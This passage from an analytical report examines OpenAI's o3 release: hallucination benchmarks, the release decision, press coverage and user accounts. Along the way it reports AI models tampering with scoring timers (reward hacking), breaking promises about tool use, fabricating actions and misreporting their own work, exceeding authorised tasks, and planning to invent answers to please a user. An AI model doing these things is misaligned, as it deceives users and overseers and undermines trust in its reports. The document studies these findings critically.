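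Two of the groups did find behaviour that bears on whether users can trust o3's account of its work. METR detected attempts at "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, in roughly 1% of o3's task attempts. On one task, o3 was supposed to make a program run faster, but in 5 of 24 experiments it successfully tampered with the scoring, for example by altering the timer. Unlike in the prime-number case, o3 did act, and its action produced a false measurement. In both cases, someone who looked only at the reported result would have thought o3 had succeeded.

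Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers or users, found that o3 sometimes promised not to use a specific tool and then used it. In its summary of these tests, OpenAI called such behaviour "relatively harmless" but wrote that everyday users should know about discrepancies between the models' statements and actions.

This warning is the closest the card comes to Transluce's finding, but it would have prepared few users for it. OpenAI placed the warning in a passage about scheming, several pages after the hallucination results, and the examples involve broken promises and concealed rule-breaking. A user who wanted to know whether o3 had really tested a number would have had to work out that the warning applied.

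The system card does not mention Transluce, but that does not show whether OpenAI knew of its findings. Transluce had early access, so it could have shared them before release, but OpenAI could also have finished the card before seeing them. If the checkpoint's label gives its date, Transluce had at most 13 days to test that version and write up the results. The released model may have differed from the checkpoint, although later reports suggest that it still showed the same behaviour.

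Using access that the public did not have, Transluce found that o3 claimed to have taken actions it had not taken, which OpenAI's two benchmarks could not have shown. Its study appeared two days before the first press articles on o3's hallucination rates, and before users described similar inventions, such as the phone calls that o3 claimed to have made in eight seconds, an example thezvi collected in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*. Public use was therefore not what first revealed these fabricated actions, but it could still show whether they occurred when nobody was trying to provoke them.

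Transluce tested only the model when it examined o3, but outside access to OpenAI's work has since expanded. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, members of its staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks to examine the company's internal alignment evaluations. They will assess how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

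## The record of the release decision

OpenAI had the PersonQA result before it released o3 on 16 April 2025. The company has not published its internal discussions, so anyone asking whether the result affected the decision has to rely on the release rules it had at the time, how it gave out access, and its later descriptions of how it reviews models.

### What the Preparedness Framework covers

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), posted the day before the release, introduced version 2 of the policy. o3 and o4-mini were the first models OpenAI launched under it. The policy, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has three "tracked categories" of dangerous capability, each with a threshold called High.

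| Tracked category | A model reaches High if it can |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | give people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat |
| Cybersecurity | automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities |
| AI self-improvement | help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant |

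OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a model that reaches High in biology or cybersecurity. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders that oversees the framework, found that o3 reached High in none of the three categories. OpenAI wrote in the system card that several biology tests showed its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In cybersecurity, o3 solved 59% of professional-level hacking challenges with 12 attempts at each, but it could not complete either of two simulated network attacks without partial solution code. Because o3 stayed below High, OpenAI did not have to write a Safeguards Report, in which it assesses its protections and the remaining risk.

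Hallucination is not a tracked category, and it is very unlikely to become one under the framework's criteria. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. PersonQA shows that hallucination is measurable. But "severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and an invented date in a biography does far less harm than that. Many small errors could add up to a large harm if, for instance, millions of people acted on wrong medical answers, but that harm would build up slowly, and people could correct much of it along the way.

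OpenAI used the same definition of severe harm to remove persuasion from the tracked categories in version 2. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported on the day of o3's release that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. If deliberate disinformation does not meet the definition, accidental falsehoods are unlikely to meet it. The timing of the update did not affect o3's hallucination result, since the list of changes from version 1 does not show hallucination as a risk that OpenAI dropped or moved.

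The framework comes closest to addressing hallucination in a table of possible safeguards against a misaligned model, which lists training for "uncertainty estimation and reliable answers". OpenAI would need such safeguards only for a model that had reached High. The framework therefore gave the company no reason to hold o3 back over a 33% hallucination rate. OpenAI notes that its wider safety work also addresses less severe risks, so an objection could still have come from another part of the review.

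### Who makes the decision

The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. Under the framework, the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision to release a model and can do so without the group's participation. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. According to the newsletter Obsolete, the group's head had been in the role for only two months when o3 came out. A former employee told the newsletter that safety procedures were so siloed that even staff could not tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept those promises.

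In the framework, OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for deployment decisions and any other context that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". The o3 system card gives the advisory group's finding and the dangerous-capability tests behind it. The hallucination results are in a different chapter, on observed safety challenges, and that passage includes no release condition or mitigation. OpenAI did describe mitigations for biological and other tracked risks, although o3 was below the threshold that would have required them.

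The lack of a release condition is good evidence that the hallucination result did not determine the terms of the release, but weaker evidence that nobody discussed it. OpenAI's leaders could have discussed the 33% hallucination rate and decided that o3's strengths outweighed it, and they would have had no obligation to mention the conversation.

### Whether OpenAI limited access

OpenAI staged the release, but the staging does not look like a response to hallucinations. Enterprise and education customers waited an extra week, and free users got only o4-mini, which hallucinated more than o3 on PersonQA. If OpenAI had been limiting access based on reliability, it would have restricted o4-mini more than o3. Cost is a more plausible explanation, since o4-mini is the smaller model.

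OpenAI could easily have left o1 in the model menu as a precaution, so that subscribers who needed a more cautious model could keep using it. Developers still had access to o1 through the API, but nothing suggests that OpenAI kept it there because of o3's error rate. OpenAI usually gives developers notice before shutting down a model.

Nearly four months passed between the announcement of o3 and its release. Willison noted in his live coverage that outside researchers could apply to test the model from the day it was announced. The PersonQA result is undated and Transluce's checkpoint is labeled early April, so the version with the 33% hallucination rate may not have existed for most of those months. The long wait therefore does not necessarily mean that OpenAI held o3 back to fix problems.

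### Days of testing instead of months

Five days before the release, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, a story Chivers (2025) summarised the same morning in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had days to evaluate o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeats a quotation from one tester, who called the change "reckless".

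OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The sources also objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints rather than the final models. OpenAI answered that the two were nearly identical. When Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the new version of the framework.

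METR, a group that tested o3, gives the report some support. It said that it had evaluated the model "in a relatively short time" and only with simple supporting software, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI puts METR's work at 15 days, which is longer than "days" might suggest but much shorter than six months.

The *Financial Times* sources were mainly worried about misuse, such as help with biological weapons. Testing for misuse can require specially trained versions of a model and outside experts. Hallucination tests such as SimpleQA are much quicker because the grading is automatic, and OpenAI found the higher hallucination rate before release despite the short testing period.

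A longer schedule might have given OpenAI time to find the cause and retrain the model, but a few more weeks might also have ended with the same admission that the cause needed more research. OpenAI published its research post on why language models hallucinate in September 2025, almost five months after o3 came out, and that post is about language models in general.

### What the result could have changed

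OpenAI published the system card on the day it released o3, after deciding to release the model. Critics could argue that disclosure failed because OpenAI published an alarming number and released the model anyway, but nobody outside the company could have used the card to argue for a delay. Publication could only affect what happened afterwards, such as whether OpenAI withdrew o3, brought back o1 or changed its rules.

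Knowing it would have to publish a bad number might have pushed OpenAI to improve it first. But this pressure was weak, because OpenAI decides what goes into its own system cards and had left SimpleQA out of several of them.

OpenAI measured o3's hallucination rate before deciding to release the model, and the result could have changed that decision. The best evidence that OpenAI had no formal process for letting the result do so comes from its review of another failure, published 16 days after o3's release.

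On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how the company reviewed ChatGPT models before launch. The tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but had used those tests more to track overall progress "rather than block a launch directly".

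This passage describes OpenAI's process for ChatGPT models in general, two weeks after the o3 launch. It does not mention o3, so somebody may have raised the PersonQA regression before release. But given the process it describes, o3 probably did not have to stay below a set hallucination rate to pass.

The GPT-4o failure had a different origin. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the offline evaluations and a small user trial looked good, and the company launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

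In the same post, OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as "blocking concerns" in its safety reviews. It said it would block launches based on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, even if trials with users went well. The post sets no threshold for blocking a launch. It does not say whether a higher hallucination rate than the previous model's would be enough, or how large a gain elsewhere could make up for it, so OpenAI could have applied this rule to o3 and still released it.

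The commitment came two weeks after the headlines about o3, and hallucination is first on its list, so the coverage may have had some influence. But OpenAI attributes the change to the sycophancy episode, which affected a far larger audience. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. The company also showed that it could withdraw a model quickly when it wanted to, by replacing the GPT-4o update within days, while o3 stayed in the menu.

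### Later releases

*o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, by thezvi, quotes a post from o3's launch in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he expected o3-pro to follow "in a few weeks". OpenAI released o3-pro on 10 June, almost eight weeks later. Altman's forecast was too vague for that gap to be evidence that OpenAI delayed the model because of hallucinations.

o3-pro was also an early test of the new commitment. OpenAI released it less than six weeks after promising to treat hallucination as a blocking concern, but relied on the existing o3 card instead of publishing new hallucination results. o3-pro spends longer on each answer, which may make it more reliable than o3, but readers could not tell from the April results.

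GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a more likely example of a lasting effect from o3's higher hallucination rate. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 system card that reducing factual hallucinations was one of its focuses in training the new models, and it reported much lower rates than o3's. The o3 result could have prompted that focus, but OpenAI had many other reasons to want fewer errors, and it did not say in the card when the work began.

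The closest case to a launch blocked over hallucination came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and went beyond the tasks users had authorised. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the *Journal* did not name.

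| | o3 | GPT-4o update | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April 2025 | April 2025 | September 2026 |
| Warning before launch | Twice o1's hallucination rate on PersonQA | Some testers felt its behaviour was off | Worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations |
| Decision | Released | Released, then withdrawn within days | Shelved |

By 2026, OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model gave unreliable accounts of its own work. This closely resembles the behaviour that Transluce found in o3, which claimed to have run code when it had not. The decision fits OpenAI's 2025 commitment to treat deception and reliability as launch-blocking concerns. It does not show that a high rate of factual errors alone would stop a launch, because the reported problems were about the model's conduct.

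According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the new model gave up on tasks less often, but it also continued working when it should have asked permission. o3 similarly answered more questions than o1 and made more errors as a result. OpenAI did not know the cause of either regression. It released o3 and called for more research, but withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and planned to investigate first.

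The risks were greater at the second decision because GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to carry out complex tasks with little supervision, and a false report could hide an unsafe action from the person responsible for it. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face that July, and OpenAI had since paused reinforcement learning on its latest deployment models for two weeks to strengthen its monitoring and security. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI would have treated o3 differently under its 2026 standards, or whether it applies those standards only to models that can do more damage.

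### Whether OpenAI should have released o3

The most direct argument for releasing o3 is that it gave more right answers than o1 on PersonQA. But wrong answers rose by even more, and users cannot easily tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

OpenAI could reasonably argue that, for a large share of factual questions, PersonQA understates how reliable o3 is in ChatGPT, where the model can search the web. But o3 does not search every time, and developers can use it without a search tool. The system card includes no hallucination results with browsing on, so at launch the public had to trust that browsing reduced hallucinations. Web search also does not stop a model from falsely claiming that it ran a program.

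The case for release is stronger when it includes o3's abilities beyond recalling facts. thezvi thought o3 was most impressive at combining tools and persisting with a task. In METR's tests, o3 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 50% reliability, and METR found it more capable than other public models. o3 was also safer than o1 in some respects. Apollo Research found less scheming in its tests of o3, and when users tried to trick the models into identifying people from photographs, o3 behaved correctly 95% of the time and o1 77%. Delaying o3 until its hallucination rate came down would have delayed these benefits too. However, o3's wrong answers about people don't help a user who values it for programming, and OpenAI could have offered o3 for such work while directing factual questions elsewhere.

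Another argument is that some problems only appear in use. OpenAI's post on sycophancy says that real-world use helps the company notice subtle changes in a model's behaviour. Hallucinations are hard to detect this way, because a user who does not know the right answer cannot report a wrong one and may give a thumbs-up to a fluent invention. OpenAI had just seen user feedback favour agreeable answers in GPT-4o. It also already knew about o3's regression, so it did not need the public to discover it.

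The main argument against release is that OpenAI did not understand the regression. A company that does not know why a model invents more facts about people cannot predict where else the model will do so, or promise that the next version will be better. GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI can hold a model back while it looks for a cause.

The best defense of releasing o3 is that its error rate was not unusual for ChatGPT. GPT-4o, which most users had at the time, scored 30% on PersonQA, close to o3's 33%. If 33% was too high to release, OpenAI should arguably have withdrawn GPT-4o too. Developers also rarely know exactly why a model behaves as it does. A rule against unexplained regressions would block nearly every release, since new models tend to get worse at something.

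That reply works well for someone who moved to o3 from GPT-4o, but less well for someone who had been using o1. On 16 April, OpenAI replaced o1, which declined many questions it could not answer, with a model that guessed. The evidence makes a good case for leaving o1 in the menu alongside o3 until OpenAI understood the difference, which would have kept nearly all the benefits of the release. The case for withholding o3 altogether is not strong.

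## What users were told, and what they and the press reported

OpenAI reported the hallucination result in the system card but did not mention PersonQA or hallucinations in the launch post, which more users probably read. In the post, OpenAI called o3 and o4-mini its smartest models to date and a step change in what ChatGPT could do. It directly compared o3's errors with o1's only once, reporting that outside experts had found that o3 made 20% fewer major errors on difficult real-world tasks.

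### Fewer major errors, more hallucinations

OpenAI did not name the experts or say how many took part. It wrote that o3 did especially well in programming, business and consulting, and creative ideation, but did not list the tasks or define a major error. It also left out the numbers behind the 20% reduction, which could be a fall from 50 major errors to 40 or from 5 to 4. The Decoder reported the figure as OpenAI's claim, and outsiders had no way to check it.

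The claim is compatible with the PersonQA result because the two assessments measure different faults. Suppose a shopkeeper asks o1 and o3 for a plan to open a second branch. o1 miscalculates the rent, so its plan would lose money, but it writes almost nothing about the town. o3 gets the rent right and adds a paragraph of local history with two invented dates. A business expert would probably find one major error, in o1's plan, while a fact-checker would find two hallucinations, both in o3's.

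The experts may also have judged o3 with web search on. OpenAI wrote that the experts found the new models' answers more useful and easier to verify, partly because the answers included web sources. On PersonQA, o3 almost certainly had to answer from memory, so some of the improvement the experts saw could have come from web search.

It is less clear whether the experts would have noticed invented facts. A programmer can run code and see it fail, but an invented statistic in a business memo looks like any other until someone checks it. OpenAI did not say whether the experts checked individual facts. So although the 20% figure is reasonable evidence that o3 did difficult work better than o1, it is poor evidence of how many false details that work contained.

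### What users could find out on release day

The launch post linked to the system card, which contained the hallucination table, but readers had little reason to look for the table there. OpenAI put the link at the end of a passage on dangerous capabilities and said the card had detailed results from tests for those capabilities. OpenAI's landing page for the card opens with tools, training and the Preparedness Framework.

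ChatGPT's interface also gave subscribers no way to learn that o3 hallucinated more often than o1. The standing notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes covers every model, and the model menu only listed the new names in place of the old ones.

Free users had even more reason to get the wrong impression. They could try o4-mini by selecting "Think" before sending a question, which sounds like a way to get a more careful answer. On PersonQA, o4-mini's hallucination rate was 48%, compared with 30% for GPT-4o, the model most people were using. Web search may have narrowed or removed that gap in ChatGPT, but OpenAI published no figures showing whether it did.

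OpenAI's staff encouraged high expectations. At the launch event, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said top scientists had told OpenAI that the models produced useful new ideas (Buntz, 2025). Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes an OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, telling people to ignore all the benchmarks because o3's most important feature was its use of tools. That was fair advice for someone choosing a model for research or debugging, but bad advice for someone who wanted facts from the model's memory, since a benchmark was the best available warning about hallucination.

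### From one table to fifty articles

TechCrunch was the first to report the PersonQA result, according to Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors*. TechCrunch's 18 April story also included observations that were not in the system card. It described Transluce's findings on fabricated actions and quoted Kian Katanforoosh, who runs the training company Workera. According to TechSpot, his team had been using o3 for coding and rated it above its competitors, but found that it sometimes supplied broken web links.

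Most of the articles that followed drew on TechCrunch or the system card. Futurism repeated the reports of dead links and Transluce's example of an imaginary MacBook. It also quoted what Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, had told TechCrunch, which was that the company was still researching hallucinations across all its models and continually working on accuracy. Felix did not say why o3 had done worse than o1 or suggest that users do anything differently.

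The OECD monitor lists about fifty articles on the hallucination rates published from 18 to 25 April. Some headlines made the result sound broader than it was. Several Korean headlines gave ChatGPT a hallucination rate of 48%, which was o4-mini's score on PersonQA. A headline in the Korean business daily Maeil called the new models' rate an all-time high, although GPT-4o-mini had scored 52% on the same test in the o1 system card.

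Other articles mentioned older cases of harm alongside the new figures. According to the monitor's automatically generated descriptions, the Spanish site Xataka mentioned court documents that cited invented cases, and the Indian site MediaNama mentioned defamatory claims about a person. The descriptions do not link either example to o3, which had been out for only five days, but readers could easily have taken both as results of its error rate.

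Simon Willison was right to doubt that the result deserved dozens of headlines, because repeated coverage of one table adds no evidence. But many ChatGPT subscribers do not read system cards, and the headlines gave them information that OpenAI had left out of its launch post.

The *New York Times* returned to the subject in May with an article that also appeared in The Star as *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025). The reporters added interviews with researchers and company founders, the SimpleQA scores, and test results from Vectara, a company that measures how faithfully models summarise documents. They did not describe anyone finding an error in o3's output. The article opens with the case of Cursor, a maker of programming software, whose customer support bot invented a rule limiting customers to one computer. The case shows how a hallucination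 can harm a business, but it is not evidence about o3 because the reporters do not identify the model behind the bot.

The article also mentions early on hallucination rates "as high as 79%" on one test. This is o4-mini's score on SimpleQA, a test made up of questions selected because earlier models had answered them incorrectly. The article names the test and gives the models' scores only later, and the reporters do not mention how the questions were selected. Someone who stopped reading early could have concluded that a new chatbot gets four out of five answers wrong in everyday use.

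TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting smarter, but its hallucinations are spiraling* went further, describing the result as an investigation by OpenAI that the *Times* had shared. This made a routine table that had been public since April look like a new inquiry. "Spiraling" also suggests a continuing rise, but the table compared o1 with two models released on the same day.

OpenAI's reply to the *Times* was more specific than its reply to TechCrunch. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, acknowledged the higher rates in o3 and o4-mini and said the company was working to reduce them. She also said hallucinations were not inherently more common in reasoning models. PC Gamer presented this as OpenAI pushing back, but the company's own results support her claim. o1, a reasoning model, had a much lower hallucination rate on PersonQA than GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model.

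A critic of the *Times* article offered another defence in Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025). Sanders, who thinks people should use generative AI twice as much as they do, argued that o3 hallucinates more because it takes "more swings at the plate". This is close to OpenAI's own remark that o3 makes more claims. The PersonQA totals partly support the argument, but extra attempts only help users who can tell which answers are correct.

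### What users reported

Users' accounts add more than most of the articles. Mowshowitz collected many of them in two posts. The table lists those detailed enough to assess, along with Katanforoosh's account.

| User and task | What o3 did | Search or code tools | How the user could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Wildeford, drafting an email | Claimed he had done something he had not | Not stated | He knew what he had done |
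| Nathan Labenz, planning a trip | Made up details about Airbnb hosts | Not stated | o3 admitted it when he asked |
| Albert Didriksen, estimating his chance of a Fulbright stipend | Said about a third of alternates succeed, citing private chats and in-person conversations | Not stated | o3 could not have had those conversations |
| Davidad, looking for oatmeal | Claimed to have phoned a café several times in eight seconds | Not stated | The calls were impossible |
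| Daniel Litt, advanced mathematics | Did very well with suitable tools, but hallucinated a lot without them | Compared both | He is a mathematician |
| Kian Katanforoosh's team, coding | Supplied dead web links | Not stated | They tried the links |

Most of these errors are unlike those that PersonQA counts. Wildeford's email contained a false statement about the user's own life, which no reference work could confirm or refute. In Didriksen's case, o3 invented a source. His account includes no independent check of the one-third figure, so it might be right, but o3 gave him no real basis for it. Davidad's phone calls are fabricated actions of the kind Transluce had already found. Because he was only looking for breakfast, they show that o3 could fabricate actions without an investigator trying to provoke it, which had been one doubt about Transluce's study.

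o3 admitted its invention when Labenz questioned it, but other users found it stubborn. Srivatsan Sampath described arguing with it for hours, and another user, Mena Fleischman, said that it would not back down after a mistake. Fleischman added that o1 had behaved the same way, so this was not a new fault in o3.

Another user gave o3 a hard puzzle and reported that its visible reasoning included a plan to make up an answer that would satisfy him. Such a plan resembles the "intentional hallucinations" OpenAI had counted in o1-preview. The same collection includes the reply "We are working on it!" from Stephen McAleer, who worked at OpenAI.

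### Whether o3 could look things up

OpenAI's hallucination tests almost certainly had browsing off, but o3 in ChatGPT could search the web and run Python by default, according to thezvi. If Wildeford, Labenz, Didriksen and Davidad used the default settings, o3 invented things even though it could have searched. Their accounts would then add to the system card, which has no hallucination results for o3 with search available. But none of the four accounts includes the settings or shows whether o3 searched and misread a page or never searched.

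At launch, the API did not yet give developers built-in web search and code tools within the model's reasoning, though OpenAI wrote that it would "soon". Until then, a developer who called o3 directly without connecting a search tool got answers from memory, much as in PersonQA. This could explain Katanforoosh's dead links if his team was using the API, because a model without search has to reconstruct a web address from memory, and one wrong character is enough to break it.

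Litt's comparison is the most informative because he looked at o3 with and without suitable tools. It supports OpenAI's argument that tools make o3 more reliable, at least in mathematics. It also shows that argument's limits, since ChatGPT lacked the specialised mathematical tools that some of his problems needed.

Colin Fraser gave o3 490 addition problems with numbers of 40 to 100 digits, and it got 87% right. Mowshowitz found it odd that o3 had not used Python, which would have got them all right. If Fraser was using ChatGPT, Python was probably available. If he was using the API without a code tool, the result shows only that o3 is unreliable at very long sums without one.

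Other users were very impressed with o3. Pavel Panchekha wrote in *ChatGPT o3 is the Real Deal*, just over a week after the release, that he had long been sceptical of language models but was "blown away" by this one. The programmer Victor Taelin praised its debugging, and the executive Dan Shipper listed its willingness to say "I don't know" among its strengths. Shipper's impression is hard to reconcile with the PersonQA results, in which o3 abstained far less than o1, but he may have asked it different kinds of questions.

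Users' praise for o3 is no better than their complaints as evidence of its factual accuracy. Chelsea Voss, an OpenAI employee, wrote that a five-minute conversation with o3 had taught her fifteen useful things about recovering from a cold, and that it drew on many good sources. She did not mention checking them. All fifteen may have been correct, but her satisfaction doesn't show that they were, because a convincing false tip would have pleased her just as much.

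### Why these accounts cannot give an error rate

Calculating a hallucination rate requires the number of answers as well as the number of errors. Wildeford came closest to providing both when he reported three clear fabrications in about ten hours of use. If he read 100 answers, which is only a guess, 3% contained a fabrication he noticed. If he read 30, the rate would be 10%. Neither figure could be compared with the 33% on PersonQA, because he was not asking o3 a set of questions about people and did not check every statement.

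Sampath's estimate looks more like a rate, since he wrote that o3 was brilliant 75% of the time and lying 25% of the time. But he was giving an impression without a count, so the similarity between his 25% and OpenAI's 33% isn't meaningful. Fraser did count, but his result applies only to long addition.

Users also notice implausible errors much more easily than plausible ones. Mowshowitz wrote in thezvi that o3's lies were not even plausible, which he considered good news. People tend to catch and retell a story about a café phone call that could not have happened, but they usually don't comment on a wrong birth year in an otherwise sensible biography. PersonQA is designed to catch errors like the wrong birth year, so public complaints and OpenAI's test pick up largely different errors.

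Mowshowitz's experience shows that a user's report of no problems is weak evidence that there are none. He wrote that o3 did not seem to lie to him, and guessed that his custom instructions and way of asking questions might be the reason. He expected the objection that he had not noticed the lies, and answered that he was good at spotting such things. Right after he sent the draft saying this, o3 made up answers to his question about summer camps.

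Press coverage makes the number of complaints harder still to interpret. Roughly, the number of complaints posted online is

answers given × error rate × chance of noticing an error × chance of posting about it.

If headlines make people twice as likely to notice an error and twice as likely to post about it, the number of complaints quadruples even though the model is no worse than before. New models also attract more complaints because many people test them hard in the first week and discuss what they find.

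Press coverage cannot have prompted every report of o3 inventing things. Katanforoosh's remark was in the first news story about the result, and Transluce's testers had seen fabricated actions before the card was published. It is harder to tell whether the coverage influenced later complaints. In his first review of o3, Mowshowitz put users' complaints directly below the PersonQA scores and wrote that real-world feedback reflected the test. The complaints support the view that o3 often invented things, but they do not confirm that it did so twice as often as o1, because almost nobody was putting the same questions to both models.

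### Whether the published rate changed what people expected

The evidence on expectations is anecdotal and comes from heavy users, many of whom write about AI for a living. Mowshowitz is the clearest example of someone who read the hallucination result and took it into account. He worried about the rate but planned to use o3 for most of his questions and to have Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude check its work when accuracy mattered. The disclosure may have made him more careful, but by his second post he was using o3 for most queries, though he still called it a liar.

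Others seem to have adjusted because of their own experience. Wildeford had Claude reword o3's output and still thought o3 had the most raw intelligence of any model. Sampath could not tell when o3 was lying, so he went back to Gemini, although he considered it less sharp. One user turned off ChatGPT's memory of past conversations because he blamed it for hallucinations.

ChatGPT Plus subscribers also reportedly got only 50 o3 messages a week, so challenging an answer left fewer for new questions. Sampath wrote that he was afraid to argue too much because of the limit. For such a user, a published error rate is useful mainly as a reason to verify answers outside ChatGPT.

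These users knew a lot about AI and were looking for faults, so they are a poor guide to how most subscribers reacted. People who never saw the headlines had to rely on OpenAI's launch claims and a general notice about mistakes. To test whether the disclosure itself had an effect, a researcher could show half of a group of users the PersonQA result before they used o3 and compare how often each half checked the model's answers. This would separate the effect of knowing the result from the effect of being misled by a false answer.

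OpenAI later became more direct with the public, writing in its September 2025 post on the causes of hallucination that "ChatGPT also hallucinates" and that GPT-5 still did so, though less often. But people do not see a research post or a system card table while they are reading an answer. More than a year after o3's release, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reported that using chatbots still encourages people to assume that polished answers are correct, and that even AI experts fall for false ones.

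## Benchmarks run by others after release

Two outside leaderboards gave o3 and o1 the same material and counted their errors the same way, a fair comparison that few ChatGPT users could make. On both, o3 made things up more than twice as often as o1. In both tests, the models worked from a supplied text. Outside tests of recall from memory, which PersonQA and SimpleQA measure, provide much less evidence about the change from o1 to o3.

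### Summarising a supplied document

Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023) tests models on summarising short documents, mostly news articles, using only the facts in the passage, so they have no need to search the web. The edition of 29 April 2025, 13 days after o3's release, covers 831 documents. Vectara started with 1,000 and dropped those that at least one model refused to summarise.

HHEM-2.1, a detection model the company trained for this purpose, compares each summary with its source and marks the whole summary as consistent or hallucinated. A summary can count as hallucinated even if everything in it is true. For example, if an article about Ilse Maarten leaves out the year she took office, a summary that correctly adds "1994" still goes beyond the source.

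| Model | Summaries with a hallucination | Documents summarised | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 2.4% | 99.9% | 73.0 |
| o3 | 6.8% | 100% | 77.7 |
| o4-mini | 4.6% | 100% | 82.0 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 0.8% | 100% | 79.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 100% | 77.8 |

Of the 831 documents, o3 failed on about 57 summaries and o1 on about 20. With a sample this size, the gap of 4.4 percentage points is uncertain by about 2 points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

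OpenAI's remark that o3 makes more claims explains very little of this gap. Both models summarised practically every document, so o3's extra errors did not come from attempting tasks that o1 declined. Its summaries were only 6% longer, and if errors grew with length, that would have raised o1's rate from 2.4% to about 2.6%. o3 may have made more claims per sentence, but it would have needed far more of them to reach 6.8%.

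o3's hallucination rate in summarising was more than four times GPT-4o's, although the two models' rates on PersonQA were close. The PersonQA result is the best defence of OpenAI's decision to release o3, but someone who switched from GPT-4o to o3 for summarising got a less faithful model. o4-mini did worse than o3 on PersonQA but better at summarising, perhaps because gaps in a small model's knowledge matter less when the facts are in the text it is given.

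Vectara argues that the results also indicate how well models answer from search results, since that requires summarising what the search returned. This matters for o3 because the system card has no hallucination results with browsing on. Even when a search returns the right facts, o3 can still add claims that the results don't contain. The 6.8% is not an estimate of how often this happens in ChatGPT, where web pages may be much longer than these articles and o3 may combine several pages.

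The main weakness of the leaderboard is its automatic grader. In a later paper, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, the company says it developed a second grader, FaithJudge, because of limitations in current detection methods. (In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers from documents that a search has found.) FaithJudge is a language model that works from human-annotated examples of hallucinations, and the company reports that FaithJudge substantially improves automatic grading.

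Grading mistakes matter most when true error rates are low. Suppose HHEM caught every real hallucination but also wrongly flagged 2% of sound summaries. The true rates would then be about 0.4% for o1 and 4.9% for o3. The gap would hardly change, but o3's rate would be twelve times o1's instead of nearly three times. The difference of about four points is therefore more reliable than the ratio. It would mislead only if HHEM made more mistakes on one model's summaries than on the other's.

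The edition of 12 August 2025 repeats the earlier scores for o1 and o3, which Vectara probably carried over without testing the models again. It also lists o4-mini at two other reasoning-effort settings, with hallucination rates of 5.1% at high effort and 6.8% at low. Changing this setting can therefore move a model's score by about two points, which is half the gap between o1 and o3.

Vectara later replaced the documents, around the time Google released Gemini 3 Pro. The new set has more than 7,700 articles, some of them much longer, in fields that include law, medicine and finance. Rates rose sharply on the new set. GPT-5 had scored 1.4% at high effort on the old documents, but Vectara puts it above 10% on the new ones. Comparing that figure with o3's 6.8%, which came from the old documents, would wrongly suggest that GPT-5 is the less faithful summariser. The announcement discusses neither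 o1 nor o3, so the April 2025 scores are still the ones to use for comparing those two models.

### Questions that the text does not answer

*Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?*, a blog post written days after the release of o3-pro in June 2025, points to another leaderboard on which o3 did much worse than o1. The leaderboard's maintainer gives models recent articles and 201 questions that a person has confirmed the articles do not answer. Any answer to one of these is made up. The models also get 2,612 questions that the articles do answer, to measure how often they wrongly decline to answer. The scores below are from August 2025.

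| | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered a question that had no answer | 10.9% | 24.8% |
| Failed to answer a question that had one | 12.6% | 4.0% |

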